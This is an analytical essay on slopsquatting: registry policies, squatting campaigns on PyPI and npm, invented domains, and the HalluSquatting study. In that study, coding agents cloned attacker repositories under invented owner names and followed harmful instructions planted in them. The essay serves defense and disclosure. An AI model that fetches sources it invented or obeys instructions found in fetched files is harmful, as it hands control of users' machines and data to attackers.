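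According to its description, the package also "attempts to clean up the agent environment". Someone who installed it by mistake might not want a stranger's program changing their machine, even if the stranger meant well. The installable file for `mcp-verify` is only 3.5 kilobytes, so it probably does very little.

Most people on the forum were unimpressed. The most popular reply came from someone who had tried well-meant mass registration before. This person told the volunteers to email PyPI's administrators, who could prohibit the names, and said that SquatGuard's approach was extra work and broke *PEP 541*, PyPI's name-retention policy. Another participant objected that the volunteers had made themselves gatekeepers. Honest developers would now need their permission to use one of the names, and an attacker might persuade them to hand one over. This participant considered the danger theoretical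 and suggested a tool that checks an agent's packages against a list of approved ones.

Others thought the project was misguided. One wrote that invented names were the responsibility of "vibe coders", people who let AI write software without checking it closely. Another pointed out that names that don't start with `mcp-` carry the same danger, and argued that placeholders encourage newcomers to trust PyPI when they should learn not to run unknown code.

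One of the volunteers replied that large companies were spending millions of dollars to persuade less skilled people to work in ways that experienced programmers know to be risky. Many of these people were new to PyPI, and the project aimed to protect and teach them. The volunteers had said from the start that they didn't need to run the project forever and would welcome an institution taking over.

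This reply is a good answer to those who blamed the users. Advice about unknown code doesn't help someone who has never heard it, and a placeholder page shows them the advice just after they make the mistake, if a person rather than an agent reads it. The claim that the danger was theoretical also looks weak after `react-codeshift`. But the reply doesn't explain why the volunteers should hold the names when PyPI could block them, or how they would decide who deserves a name.

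### What PyPI's rules allow

*PEP 541* (Langa, 2017) set out the policy that the forum accused SquatGuard of breaking. It bans empty packages as name squatting, with no exception for good intentions, and Lanyado's package clearly broke that rule. SquatGuard could argue that displaying a warning is a function, but the policy also excludes projects that use PyPI for unintended purposes. npm also had a rule against squatting when Langa wrote, so the same complaint may apply to Eriksen's placeholder.

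The policy partly supports the worry about gatekeepers. PyPI never reassigns a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach. If the owner has disappeared, a developer who wants the name for a different project must show that the project exists and is notable, that they tried to contact the owner, and that no other name would do. The old package must also have had no release for a year and, judging by its downloads, have no users. A placeholder often installed by mistake would have trouble meeting that last condition, so the developer would do better to report it as squatting.

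Researchers face a separate obstacle in PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which excludes content used for research into vulnerabilities, malware or exploits, including bug bounties. PyPI describes itself as a place for code that people install and run, "and not for research". The present wording fairly clearly rules out an experiment like Lanyado's, which used a package to test whether an attack would work. A researcher might argue that the clause doesn't cover a harmless package, because it appears under a heading about active malware and exploits. The penalties include losing the account, and under the policy PyPI's staff do not reverse them.

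PyPI has tolerated more than its rules allow, so anyone who registers a name defensively is relying on its administrators' discretion. When forum users began reporting harmless misspellings as malware, an administrator asked them to stop and explained in *Typo squatting on PyPI* that PyPI would leave most such packages alone unless there were clear signs of "what they are today, not what they may become". The `ntlk` package stayed up for about seven months before PyPI removed it and blocked the name. PyPI was still serving `mcp-verify` in November 2026, six months after its release.

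In the Python community's 2020 discussion *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, a contributor to the Linux distribution Fedora proposed letting people reserve certain names with placeholders, which would be empty packages with a written reason. The contributor argued that a placeholder can explain to users why a name is unavailable much better than a block can, and that it takes up administrators' time only if somebody disputes it. An administrator answered that blocking a list of names was easier than dealing with the disputes, and the contributor dropped the proposal.

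Blocking names can also stop honest users from registering them. PyPI had blocked a list of names on Fedora's behalf, and the contributor later learned that the maintainer of libiio, a real project, had been told the name was taken and had published under another one.

### When an outsider should claim a name

Speed is the best argument for defensive registration. In September 2017 Benjamin Bach and Hanno Böck began claiming PyPI names that people might mistake for parts of Python's standard library. They reported blocking about 7,500 attempted installations in four days, according to Python's incident report (2017). They didn't have to wait for anyone to agree there was a problem. Someone who finds that several companies' models recommend the same nonexistent package could also register its name without waiting.

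An outsider couldn't practically register all 200,000 or so names in the 2024 study, though. They could register the few dozen that many models invent, such as the 41 that PyPI told Churilov were open to registration, but they could email a list that short to PyPI instead.

Defensive packages also look suspicious. The malicious packages that Python's security team removed in 2017 sent the user's name and the name of their computer to a server during installation. Bach and Böck's packages also contacted a server during installation, to count the attempts, and so did `ntlk`. An administrator has to read the code to tell defensive packages from malicious ones. Registering many names at once makes the problem worse. Phylum's *A PyPI typosquatting campaign post mortem* describes an attacker who registered about 900 misspelled names in a couple of days to steal cryptocurrency, and a volunteer claiming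 names in bulk would at first look much the same.

The protection also lasts only as long as the owner's account stays secure. SquatGuard publishes its PyPI packages through an automated process on GitHub, so an intruder who took over its GitHub account could probably publish malware under all of those names at once. That could be worse than a new malicious package, because a user who follows Durnas's advice to check when a package was registered would see a date from months earlier. The owner of `ntlk` now recommends against uploading such packages for much the same reason, and considers PyPI's block on the name safer than relying on a stranger's promise.

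Some placeholders have lasted well. In 2011 Will Leinweber registered `bundle` on the Ruby language's registry for people who meant to install `bundler`, and the package installs `bundler` for them. It has had 8 million downloads, and *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) calls this kind of registration a public service. But a single account controls the package, and an attacker would want access to it.

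The forum's advice seems right for PyPI. An outsider should write to the administrators first, and register a name only if nobody answers and people or agents are already trying to install it. The case for registering is stronger on npm, where Churilov found no suitable way to report an unclaimed name. Anyone who registers a name should make the installation fail with a message naming the correct package, if there is one, and offer the name to the registry.

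## What the package registries know and what they block

When somebody tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry returns error 404, the web's standard code for "not found", and can record the request. These records, known as *404 logs*, list the nonexistent packages that people and AI agents try to install, and registries can collect them without querying a model. An outsider who emails PyPI about an invented name may therefore be reporting something its administrators could have looked up.

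### What failed requests show

A sweep estimates how often a model answers a question with an invented name, but not how many users ask that question or how many then run the install command. A registry's 404 log reflects all three. If $N$ users ask the question in a day, the model gives the name with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of the users who see the name try to install it, the registry should get about $N \times p \times s$ failed requests. For example, if 10,000 users ask, the model gives the name 5% of the time, and a fifth of the users who see it try to install it, the registry should get about 100 failed requests that day. At the same install rate, a name that the model gives 90% of the time, but for a question that only five users ask, would cause about one.

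The log also includes requests from models that no outsider has tested, and requests for names that agents pick up from files, such as `react-codeshift`. It can't separate AI mistakes from typing errors, but this matters less than it seems for deciding what to block, because if hundreds of machines a day request a package that doesn't exist, an attacker could exploit the name whatever caused the requests.

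Rare names are harder to spot. PyPI (2025) reported 2.56 trillion requests that year, about 81,000 a second. If a name drew only as many failed requests a day as Eriksen's placeholder drew downloads, no one would notice unless they counted failures by name over weeks. The log also has no data on a new model until people use it, whereas the developer can run a sweep before release. Once an attacker registers a name, requests for it succeed, so the log stops recording them as failures.

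Larson coined the term "slopsquatting" while he and Nesbitt were discussing how these logs could reveal the names most worth attacking. People have since described the logs as "toxic waste". Every entry is a name that someone tried to install, so a leaked log would give an attacker a list of available names ranked by the likely number of victims, which no sweep can provide.

A leaked 404 log would also expose the names of companies' private packages, because a badly configured machine may request those packages from the public registry. An attacker who publishes a package under one of those names can get code onto the company's machines, an attack known as *dependency confusion*. The security researcher Alex Birsan showed in 2021 that it worked at more than 35 companies. Birsan had to search leaked files and error messages for the private names, whereas a 404 log would list many of them.

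A registry therefore can't safely publish its request log, but its administrators could use it to block the names that people request most among packages that don't exist. PyPI's review of its security work in 2025 doesn't mention blocking names this way.

### The prohibited-name list

The PyPI help page that came up in the discussion of *PEP 752* gives four standard reasons why PyPI may refuse a new name:

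- The name matches a module in Python's standard library, the code that comes with the language.
- The name is too similar to that of an existing project.
- Another user has registered the name but hasn't released anything.
- PyPI's administrators have prohibited the name.

The help page's example of a prohibited name is `requirements.txt`. Programmers often list packages in a file of that name and install them all with `pip install -r requirements.txt`. If they forget the `-r`, pip looks for a package called `requirements.txt`. If an attacker owned that package, everyone who made this mistake would install it.

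PyPI's administrators can easily block a name by adding it through an administration page. Until 2017, they had to edit a list in PyPI's source code or register the name themselves. Finding the names to block is harder. When somebody raised misspelled names in *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, someone who was apparently an administrator asked for a list because "I don't have any way to generate common typos". A short program can generate typos, but finding invented names takes a sweep or an analysis of the logs, so administrators are even less likely to have a list of those.

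Blocking a name hurts honest publishers who want to use it, like the maintainer of libiio. They may not learn why PyPI refused it. The participant who quoted the help page was trying to explain one such refusal, but could only go through the four reasons and guess that somebody had registered the name without releasing anything.

Churilov's data allow a rough estimate of how many publishers a block would affect. People registered about 1.1% of the 2,282 invented names in his data in six months, or roughly 2% a year. Even if all of those people were honest, blocking his 104 shared names would turn away only about two publishers a year. Blocking all 205,474 names from the 2024 study would turn away about 4,500 across PyPI and npm, if the same rate applied. PyPI handled just over 500 requests about name ownership in 2025, and it had only recently cleared a nine-month backlog. So it could probably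 handle complaints about a short list, but not about a list of every name that models have invented.

### Similarity checks

PyPI treats some easily confused characters as the same when it compares names, and in 2025 it began automatically flagging possible typosquatting when someone creates a project. The checks can seem arbitrary to outsiders. One user in *Typo squatting on PyPI* found that PyPI rejected a name beginning with `mcp-` as too close to an existing one, but let them start claiming the name of the real package `automat` with two letters swapped.

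Even a good check of this kind misses many attacks. IQT, a US non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, described a scanner called pypi-scan that looks for names within two edits of a popular package. It could detect 27 of 40 known typosquatting attacks on PyPI. The others mostly relied on users being unsure what a package was called. LWN, a free-software news site, reported that 17 of 24 names exploiting this confusion were three or more characters away from their targets.

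Most invented names are even harder to catch, since nearly half of those in the 2024 data were at least six edits from any real package. In Churilov's shared set, though, about half the names were a single edit away. A stricter threshold would catch more of the other invented names but would also reject more legitimate ones, which are often similar to each other. In 2017, Python's security team considered notifying the maintainers of the existing project instead and letting them judge the new one. That would spread the work, but a name unlike any existing one has no such maintainers to notify.

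Some forum users wanted pip to warn people about suspicious names instead of having PyPI block them. Another pointed out that pip's maintainers would then have to answer complaints from honest publishers whose users saw the warnings. PyPI would have the same problem if it labelled packages as suspicious, and volunteers would have to review the labels.

### Placeholders and reserved prefixes

npm's security placeholders stop a second attacker from taking a name that has already carried malware. They do nothing for a name that nobody has attacked yet, although npm could presumably publish the same kind of placeholder in advance. They also share a weakness with Lanyado's empty package, which is that the installation succeeds. A prohibited name on PyPI produces the ordinary "not found" error, so the user or agent at least learns that something is wrong, though not what the correct package is.

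Registries can also protect whole groups of names, as npm does with its scopes. PyPI has no scopes, but *PEP 752*, by Ofek Lev and Jarek Potiuk, proposes letting organisations reserve an ordinary prefix, as they can on NuGet, the .NET registry where Lanyado found many invented names unusable. If an organisation reserved `foo`, PyPI would reject any new project called `foo-bar` from anyone else, unless the organisation opened the prefix to others. Existing projects could continue, and installation tools wouldn't need to change.

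The proposal does not protect anyone yet. In August 2026, the official index, Python Enhancement Proposals' *Packaging PEPs*, listed it as accepted, a status for proposals that "may not be implemented yet". The separate policy for deciding who gets a prefix on PyPI was still a draft.

Reserved prefixes would help where a model invents another product for a well-known company, such as a nonexistent add-on for a cloud service. They would help less with generic names. *PEP 755* (Lev, 2024), the draft policy, says that a prefix should identify its owner, have more than three characters and be in active use by the organisation. SquatGuard's `mcp` has only three characters and belongs to no single publisher on PyPI. A reservation for `foo` covers `foo-bar` but not `foobar`, and a model can invent either.

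PEP 752 would also let a registry create *hidden grants*, reservations that the public can't see. PyPI could use one to close a generic prefix that models often misuse, but this would also stop every honest newcomer from using it.

Some programmers object to the whole idea. One wrote in the discussion of *PEP 752* that it would rank companies above volunteers and give administrators more work. A commenter speaking for the software company Sentry had no strong feelings about the proposal but asked what would happen if the wrong person got a prefix, or if its owner stopped replying. Lev's draft would move paying organisations to the front of the queue and use their fees to hire reviewers, which answers the worry about workload but strengthens the objection that companies would rank above volunteers.

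### Removing packages after they appear

If an attacker gets past these measures, the registry has to remove the package. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. Since August 2024 its administrators have been able to *quarantine* a reported project, which stops people from installing it while someone investigates. They had quarantined about 140 projects by May 2026 (Hopper 2026, *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*). PyPI plans to quarantine projects automatically when they receive enough reports, and to give researchers a direct way to submit reports, but Hopper doesn't expect these changes before 2027.

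Those response times are counted from when somebody reports the package, and a report can take much longer than four hours to arrive. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. An empty package is even less likely to be reported, because it contains no malware to find. Its owner can wait for models to send users to it and then add the malware in an update.

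### The 1,525 empty projects of summer 2025

PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* describes how somebody used new accounts to publish 1,525 empty projects between 26 June and 11 July 2025. The first account appeared on 9 June, another 46 followed two days later, and 207 more appeared within four hours on 24 June. The busiest day was 30 June, when the accounts created 740 projects, about twice PyPI's daily average for that year.

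PyPI's administrators first heard about the campaign on 8 July, 12 days after its projects began to appear. A user told them that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, had recommended installing a project that did not exist. By then the campaign had published all but 28 of its projects. PyPI removed the campaign's projects and disabled the accounts.

The administrators treated the user's report as a case of slopsquatting. The report shows that a model could send people to a name involved in the campaign, but not that the people behind the campaign got their names from a model. PyPI suggested that the names came instead from the commands that popular projects provide. A project's command can have a different name from its package, as `huggingface-cli` did, so an attacker can collect such names from public documentation. Models seem to mistake command names for package names just as people do,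 so one list of commands could catch both kinds of mistake.

The projects contained no code, so nobody installed malware from them. PyPI thought the campaign might have been a rehearsal. In a real attack, the malicious code could have been available for 12 days. The campaign ended because one attentive user noticed it, and there is no sign that a sweep or PyPI's own monitoring raised an alarm. PyPI's 404 logs might still show whether people were requesting the names before June. If unrelated users had made failed requests for many of them, that would suggest the attacker picked names people were already trying to install.

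PyPI responded to the campaign by refusing new registrations from inbox.ru, the email domain behind it. This was much easier than predicting 1,525 names, but it also shut out honest people who used that provider. PyPI had earlier banned Outlook addresses in a similar way, then lifted that ban after introducing a better check on the reputation of individual addresses (PyPI, 2026).

### Nearly 800 malicious packages on npm

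The campaign that hit npm in August 2026 carried real malware. *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, an early report by the malware-tracking group OpenSourceMalware, counted 788 packages, most of them published within 48 hours. Socket's tracking page, named *Flooding Dropper* after the campaign, gives 789.

The package OpenSourceMalware examined posed as a toolkit for payments in mobile apps. When developers loaded it in their program, as its instructions described, it downloaded further malware for Windows, macOS or Linux. It had no install script, so the protection npm had introduced a month earlier did not stop it.

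Despite its title, the report doesn't show that the names came from AI models. It says that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names", and it doesn't describe comparing the names with any model's output. The Hacker News (2026) quoted that sentence, including "appear to", and attributed it to the researcher Paul McCarty. Loupia (2026) dropped the hedge in its French headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* ("Nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations").

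Other evidence points away from AI. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages*, from a company that sells software security tools, doesn't mention AI models. It reports that many package names combined a few recurring terms, such as `bigops` and `bnpl` (buy now, pay later), with other words, which a simple script can do.

Dependency confusion would explain several details better. OpenSourceMalware thinks the campaign may have grown out of an earlier one, Moika, which The Hacker News describes as dependency confusion. The attackers in both campaigns showed an interest in Russian payment companies, and names built from payment terms could plausibly match those companies' private packages. Many of the August packages also had version numbers starting with 35. Some installation tools choose the highest version they can find, so a high number can help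 a public package displace a private one. Attackers wouldn't need a high number if they were relying on a model to recommend the package name.

None of this rules out slopsquatting, and an attacker could have mixed several sources of names. But the public evidence shows only that the names look like ones a model might invent, so the campaign isn't a confirmed case. For a few dollars, a researcher could ask the main models about payment software and see whether the names come up. npm could also check its logs for failed requests for those names before August. Requests from a few company networks would suggest dependency confusion, while requests from many unrelated users would fit AI models better.

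Blocking names in advance would have done little against this campaign unless the list happened to include the ones the attacker used. Removing the packages was also slow, because the attacker spread them over many disposable accounts with only a few packages each. Sonatype says npm may have to find and review each package separately while the attacker creates more, and that both the names and the code can change. It recommends looking for similar behaviour instead. Sonatype sells this kind of detection, but its argument seems right.

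### Whether invented names are the registry's responsibility

The forum user who blamed vibe coders in *Slopsquatting for the common good* also wrote that invented names were "not PyPi's responsibility". This is fair as a statement about fault, because PyPI didn't build the models and doesn't sell their answers.

But PyPI also acts on problems it didn't cause. It blocks `requirements.txt` because of a predictable mistake that is entirely the user's. A name that several companies' models keep giving to users is just as predictable, and those users are less likely to notice anything wrong. The more popular reply in the same discussion was that SquatGuard should ask PyPI to prohibit its names, which assumes that PyPI would act on a problem it didn't cause.

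A package registry can block a package name more completely than anyone else can, because the block protects everyone who installs from that registry, whichever model or copied file the name came from. That includes people whose AI tools developers no longer maintain.

The registry's better defense is that it lacks the staff. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Bernát Gábor's Recap of the 2026 Python Packaging Summit* reports that PyPI still had only one full-time safety engineer in May 2026, although the number of new projects had grown to 3.1 times its 2024 level. The administrator who asked forum users to stop reporting harmless packages also said that he couldn't predict which ones would turn bad, because any name "has the same potential security implications". If he is right, guessing at dangerous names takes time away from removing actual malware.

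That is a good reason for PyPI not to run sweeps or guess, but a weak reason to refuse a short list that somebody else has checked. Repeated model answers are evidence of what users will try to install, unlike a name that merely looks suspicious. PyPI's review of Churilov's list suggests that its staff can handle such requests when the checking is already done.

Only the registry can analyse the 404 logs, and the work would probably need a paid engineer, at least at first. A corporate sponsor could pay for it, as one did for PyPI's system for proving where a package came from, which took the equivalent of one full-time engineer for a year, according to PEP 752. The companies that sell coding models would be obvious sponsors, since their products cause some of the failed requests.

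npm has a weaker case for leaving the problem to others. Its operator, GitHub, also earns money from Copilot, which can invent package names. Subject to its privacy terms, GitHub could compare the names that Copilot suggests with the missing packages that people request from npm. PyPI has only its half of that data.

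## One finding reported to eleven companies and projects

GitHub, which runs npm, also hosts code repositories, and AI models invent repository addresses as readily as they invent package names. According to SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (July 2026), researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit have shown how an attacker could use these invented addresses against AI agents, in an attack they call HalluSquatting.

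The researchers reported the problem to eleven companies and projects before they published. Three agreed to consider changing their products, six rejected the report, one acknowledged it without deciding anything, and one had not answered.

### What the agents did

A GitHub address consists of an owner's account name and a repository name. People who ask an agent to *clone* (download a copy of) a repository often give only its name, so the model has to supply the owner. The researchers asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The models gave the wrong owner about 0.9% of the time for the five repositories from before 2019 and 92.4% of the time for the ten from 2025, probably because most of the newer ones were too recent to be in the training data.

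An attacker can't use every wrong address. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, the owner's account didn't exist and anyone could have registered it. Many of the others named a placeholder such as "username" or a real account unconnected to the project, which only its holder could misuse. SecurityWeek quotes a rate of up to 85% for repositories, but the 27% average is a better guide to the danger because 85% is a peak.

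A developer can sweep a model thoroughly for errors before release and still learn nothing about a project that appears a month later. Some mistakes are also easier to list than others. For some repositories, a model gave the same address in at least 90% of its answers, while in the most varied case it gave 91 different addresses. Only 18 registrable addresses came from more than one model, so a list of shared mistakes would be short, but somebody would have to keep updating it.

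The researchers found higher rates for skills, the instruction files that Eriksen saw spreading an invented npm package. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on users' own machines, installs skills from its official marketplace, ClawHub, which then held more than 56,000. The researchers asked OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills ten times each. It chose a name that nobody owned in 127 of the 140 trials. For one very popular skill, four models chose the same unowned name in 38 of 40 attempts.

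The researchers picked the 14 skills because their names looked easy to get wrong, so the failure rate across ClawHub is probably well below nine in ten. They also traced some of the mistakes to ClawHub's installation guide for assistants, which ClawHub could presumably rewrite.

The tests of the whole attack gave six coding assistants 20 trials each with a single repository. Depending on the assistant, they fetched the researchers' version instead of the real one in 20% to 65% of trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42% for the assistant with the lowest result, and from about 43% to 82% for the one with the highest. The tests are good evidence that all six assistants can make the mistake, but they are too small to rank the four in between.

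Once an assistant had fetched the wrong files, it often followed harmful instructions in them. In the tests with skills, the researchers ran ten trials for each of five combinations of assistant and model, and gained control of a command line in 44 of the 50. All six failed attacks involved GPT-5.4, the only model that read all of the skill's scripts before running them.

### Safeguards, and one inconsistency

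An ethics board approved the experiments in advance. Like Lanyado and Eriksen, the researchers had to claim invented names to see what would happen, but they put working copies of the real skills and repository under those names instead of empty packages, so a stranger who arrived by mistake would have received what they had asked for. The researchers kept the repository private between experiments and deleted it and the skills at the end. They added harmful instructions to a skill only on their own test machine.

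The researchers give conflicting descriptions of the repository test. They write in their ethics statement that they added the harmful instructions only to files they had already downloaded, but in their account of the experiment they write that they briefly put the instructions in the repository itself. If the repository was public then, a stranger's agent could have fetched the instructions. The chance was small, but the researchers should have left no doubt about whether this could have happened.

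Deleting the skills also ended the protection the harmless copies gave. ClawHub reserves a deleted skill's name for 30 days, according to OpenClaw's *CLI* guide. After that, anyone could presumably have claimed the names unless ClawHub blocked them.

### The replies

Many of the replies concern *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material an AI model reads so that the model follows them as if they came from the user.

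| Date of reply (2026) | Recipient | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | GitHub | Not a security risk | Anyone may create a repository under a free name, and the danger comes from models and agents |
| 4 March | Cline, a coding assistant | Will consider warnings or other limits | Invented names and prompt injection are risks in any use of language models |
| 23 March | Cursor, a coding assistant | Ineligible for a bounty | The programme excludes prompt injection, including asking the AI to clone an untrusted repository |
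| 22 April | Google | Filed a bug, and the product team will decide whether to fix it | None |
| 6 May | OpenAI | Out of scope | Model answers don't count without a verifiable effect on the security of a service the programme covers |
| 6 May | OpenClaw | Out of scope | The user chose to install the skill, and OpenClaw trusts installed skills |
| 7 May | Anthropic | Closed as "informative" and redirected to a second mailbox, which had not answered | The programme excludes invented names, other companies' products and dependency hijacking |
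| 7 and 19 May | xAI | Redirected to the safety team, which acknowledged the report | The bounty doesn't cover problems with models |
| 16 May | ClawHub | Considering reserved names and stricter checks | The risk is real, but owning a name doesn't get malware past ClawHub's security checks |
| 23 May | NanoClaw, an assistant that can use ClawHub | Not a vulnerability | The attack stays inside the *container*, a sealed-off environment in which the agent runs |
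| None | ZeroClaw, another such assistant | None, after a report on 15 May | None |

Some of these decisions were only about whether the researchers qualified for a payment. A company can refuse a bounty and still improve its product. The researchers also spoke to security engineers at OpenAI. The earliest replies came before the researchers had gathered some of their evidence, since they ran many of their Cursor tests on a version from April. However, none of the eleven had told them that it had completed a fix.

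### Refusals with a sound basis

GitHub has the best case for refusing. It let someone create a repository under an available name, which is its normal service, and the attacker needed no access to the real project. The researchers suggest allowing each repository name only once across the site. That would stop programmers from copying a project into their own accounts under the same name, which they routinely do to work on it. It would also give every common name to whoever took it first. A short list of blocked account names, like PyPI's list of prohibited package names, would do less damage.

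But GitHub's answer covers only its website. Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code was one of the six products that fetched the wrong repository. GitHub sends reports about that version to its parent company, Microsoft, so GitHub's refusal doesn't settle whether Copilot should check an address first. When the researchers compiled their list of replies, they were still planning to contact the makers of Copilot and Windsurf, another of the six. SecurityWeek reported in July that affected vendors, possibly including these two, had heard about the finding before publication.

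Finding the right company to report a flaw to can take weeks. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how the security company Tenable asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025. GitHub insisted on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform that Tenable couldn't use. On 6 August Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat's security instructions pointed to Microsoft, and Microsoft opened a case that day. The vendor didn't consider the flaw a security issue, because Visual Studio Code asks users whether they trust a folder. That question would be little help against HalluSquatting, since a user who thinks the agent fetched the right project would answer yes.

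NanoClaw also has a reasonable boundary: it runs each agent in a container so that a compromised agent can't reach the rest of the machine. The researchers didn't break out of the container. But NanoClaw concedes that an attacker who controls an agent can take all the data it can access. For an assistant that handles somebody's private messages, that data may be most of what needs protecting.

Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly decline to take responsibility for software they don't make. None of the nine products the researchers tested was a coding agent sold by either company. The nine did include Google's Gemini CLI, and Google was the only one of the four model developers to file a bug. A researcher who wants a model developer to act should probably demonstrate the mistake in one of that developer's own products. That doesn't always work, since Cursor refused a report about its own software.

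### Requests the user never made

Cursor compared the attack to a user asking the AI to run untrusted instructions, which in its view includes asking it to clone an untrusted repository. But the user in these tests asked for a well-known project, and the agent picked a stranger's repository instead. A programme can reasonably exclude cases where the user tells an agent to run malware, but that exclusion makes much less sense when the agent chose the source.

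OpenClaw made a similar mistake. Its security policy treats installing a skill as a decision to trust it, so whatever the skill does afterwards doesn't count as a flaw in OpenClaw. That rule is sensible when a user picks a bad skill, but here the user picked a good one and the assistant installed something else.

OpenClaw also objected that the researchers hadn't identified any code in OpenClaw that let the attack cross a security boundary. This is a fair point about how security teams classify flaws, because a check was missing rather than faulty. The missing check would have confirmed that the skill about to be installed was the one the user had named. An engineer could add it without accepting that its absence was a vulnerability.

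### The companies' best case

Every product that reads the web handles untrusted content, and people don't usually report a browser as flawed because it opens a malicious page. Programmers could clone the wrong repository and run its code long before AI agents existed. If every wrong answer from a model counted as a vulnerability, security teams would be overwhelmed with reports of problems they couldn't fix and have less time for those they could. HalluSquatting also didn't require bypassing any control. GitHub allowed an unclaimed name to be registered, and the agent ran a command it had permission to run.

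This is a strong argument about what a bug bounty should pay for, but a weaker reason not to change the product. A browser normally opens an address that the user typed or clicked, while these agents made up the address themselves. The companies also wouldn't have to check every answer a model gives, because this mistake happens at a recognisable moment, just before a download. Agents that searched the web first usually found the right repository, as Cursor's command-line tool did with several models.

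### Who is left responsible

Suppose a user asks Cursor, running an Anthropic model, to clone a new repository, and Cursor fetches an attacker's copy from GitHub. GitHub attributes the danger to the model and the agent. Anthropic's bounty excludes names that a model invents and other companies' agents. Under Cursor's bounty rules, the request counts as a user's decision to run untrusted material. The attack depends on all three companies' products, so each company can point to another's part in it, and a person who reports it to all three is turned down by each.

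Writing to the second mailboxes didn't help much. Anthropic reasonably referred the researchers to an address for research on model behaviour, but nobody there had replied by the time they wrote up the results. xAI's safety team sent what looks like a standard letter. The team told people who had reported model safety issues that an evaluation was under way, and directed people with security vulnerabilities to the bounty programme, which had just rejected this report. It didn't tell the researchers which kind of report theirs was. SecurityWeek has since listed a new head of vulnerability disclosure at Anthropic, but the appointment alone doesn't change which reports the company accepts.

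That leaves the user, who bears the loss but can do little to prevent it. The user could catch the mistake only if the agent showed the address before acting on it, and would then have to notice that a plausible address has the wrong owner.

The agent's maker is in a much better position. It can see the request and the proposed address, and it can require a search before any download, whichever model the agent uses. A search would also work for projects created after the model was trained, which no list of names collected before release can cover. Cursor and OpenClaw should therefore have treated the finding as a defect in their products, even if they owed no bounty. Google and Cline came closer to doing so, although neither had promised a fix.

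Marketplaces have a smaller share of the responsibility. Ten days after OpenClaw closed the report, ClawHub, which is part of the same project, agreed that the risk was real but argued that an attacker would still have to get harmful content past its security checks. OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub* supports this by explaining that users normally can't install a new release until the checks finish. The experiments can't show how well the checks work, because the researchers published only harmless copies on ClawHub. But the researchers cite work by the security company Trail of Bits that got past such scanners with fairly simple techniques, and another company's count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. The checks probably stop careless attackers but not everyone who takes more care.

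### What OpenClaw has changed since

In early May, OpenClaw's instructions for installing a skill used only the skill's short name. By October, OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* guide put the publisher's name before the short name. OpenClaw doesn't connect this change with the HalluSquatting report and may have made it for other reasons. Its *HTTP API* guide already included the publisher's name in places in June.

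The longer form should help if it makes an agent look up the publisher. But an agent could invent the publisher, as models invent the owners of GitHub repositories. Searching ClawHub doesn't fully solve the problem either, because its search weights matching words more than popularity. The top result may be a little-known skill with a closer name, so the agent still has to check who published it.

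OpenClaw now also checks the status of most community skills before downloading them, and refuses any that ClawHub has marked as malicious or blocked. If ClawHub has only flagged a skill for review, OpenClaw prints a link to the findings and downloads it anyway. That may be enough when a person is installing the skill, but an agent might never pass the link on to its user.

OpenClaw's formal position had changed less. In July, the project still excluded reports of attacks that rely only on prompt injection and don't cross a security boundary. Public documents show no comparable change by the other companies that refused the report.

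ClawHub already has a tool that could make some invented names harmless. A publisher who owns two skills can merge them, and the old name then redirects to the remaining skill. The publisher of a popular skill could therefore register the name that models invent for it and merge it into the real skill. This would be better than a block on PyPI or an empty placeholder, because the user would get the right skill.

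Somebody would have to tell the publisher first, and the researchers' list of recipients doesn't include the publishers of the skills they tested. ClawHub's staff can also reserve or redirect names through the process described in OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*. But that process is for ownership disputes, and OpenClaw tells people not to use it for urgent vulnerability reports. It also normally starts with a public post on GitHub, where an attacker could read the name and register it before the staff responded.

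## Invented web addresses and a security company's private watchlist

The HalluSquatting researchers needed other companies to act on their findings, but Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, can act on its own because it sells products that block harmful web addresses. In 2026 its research team, Unit 42, searched two AI models for domains they invented, put the unregistered ones on a private *watchlist*, and waited for someone to register them. Customers pay for this work, so it can continue for years, unlike Churilov's sweep. But the published results are weaker evidence of attackers exploiting AI models than Unit 42 claims.

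In the address `help.example.com/login`, the registered domain is `example.com`. Its owner controls the subdomain (`help`) and the path (`/login`), so when a model invents an address, an outsider can exploit the mistake only if the domain itself is made up. Anyone can register such a domain cheaply.

### Netcraft's test of login addresses

Netcraft, a company that finds and removes phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords), had looked at the problem a year earlier. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes how the company's researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands, using ordinary requests such as saying they had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 131 hostnames on 97 domains. The right brand owned 64 of the domains, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

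The 34% is a share of distinct domains, and Netcraft doesn't report how often each one came up, so the figure doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gives a bank's real domain 99 times and a wrong one once, half of its distinct domains are wrong but only 1% of its answers are. *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025), a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, soon repeated the mistake by applying the percentage to all 131 addresses.

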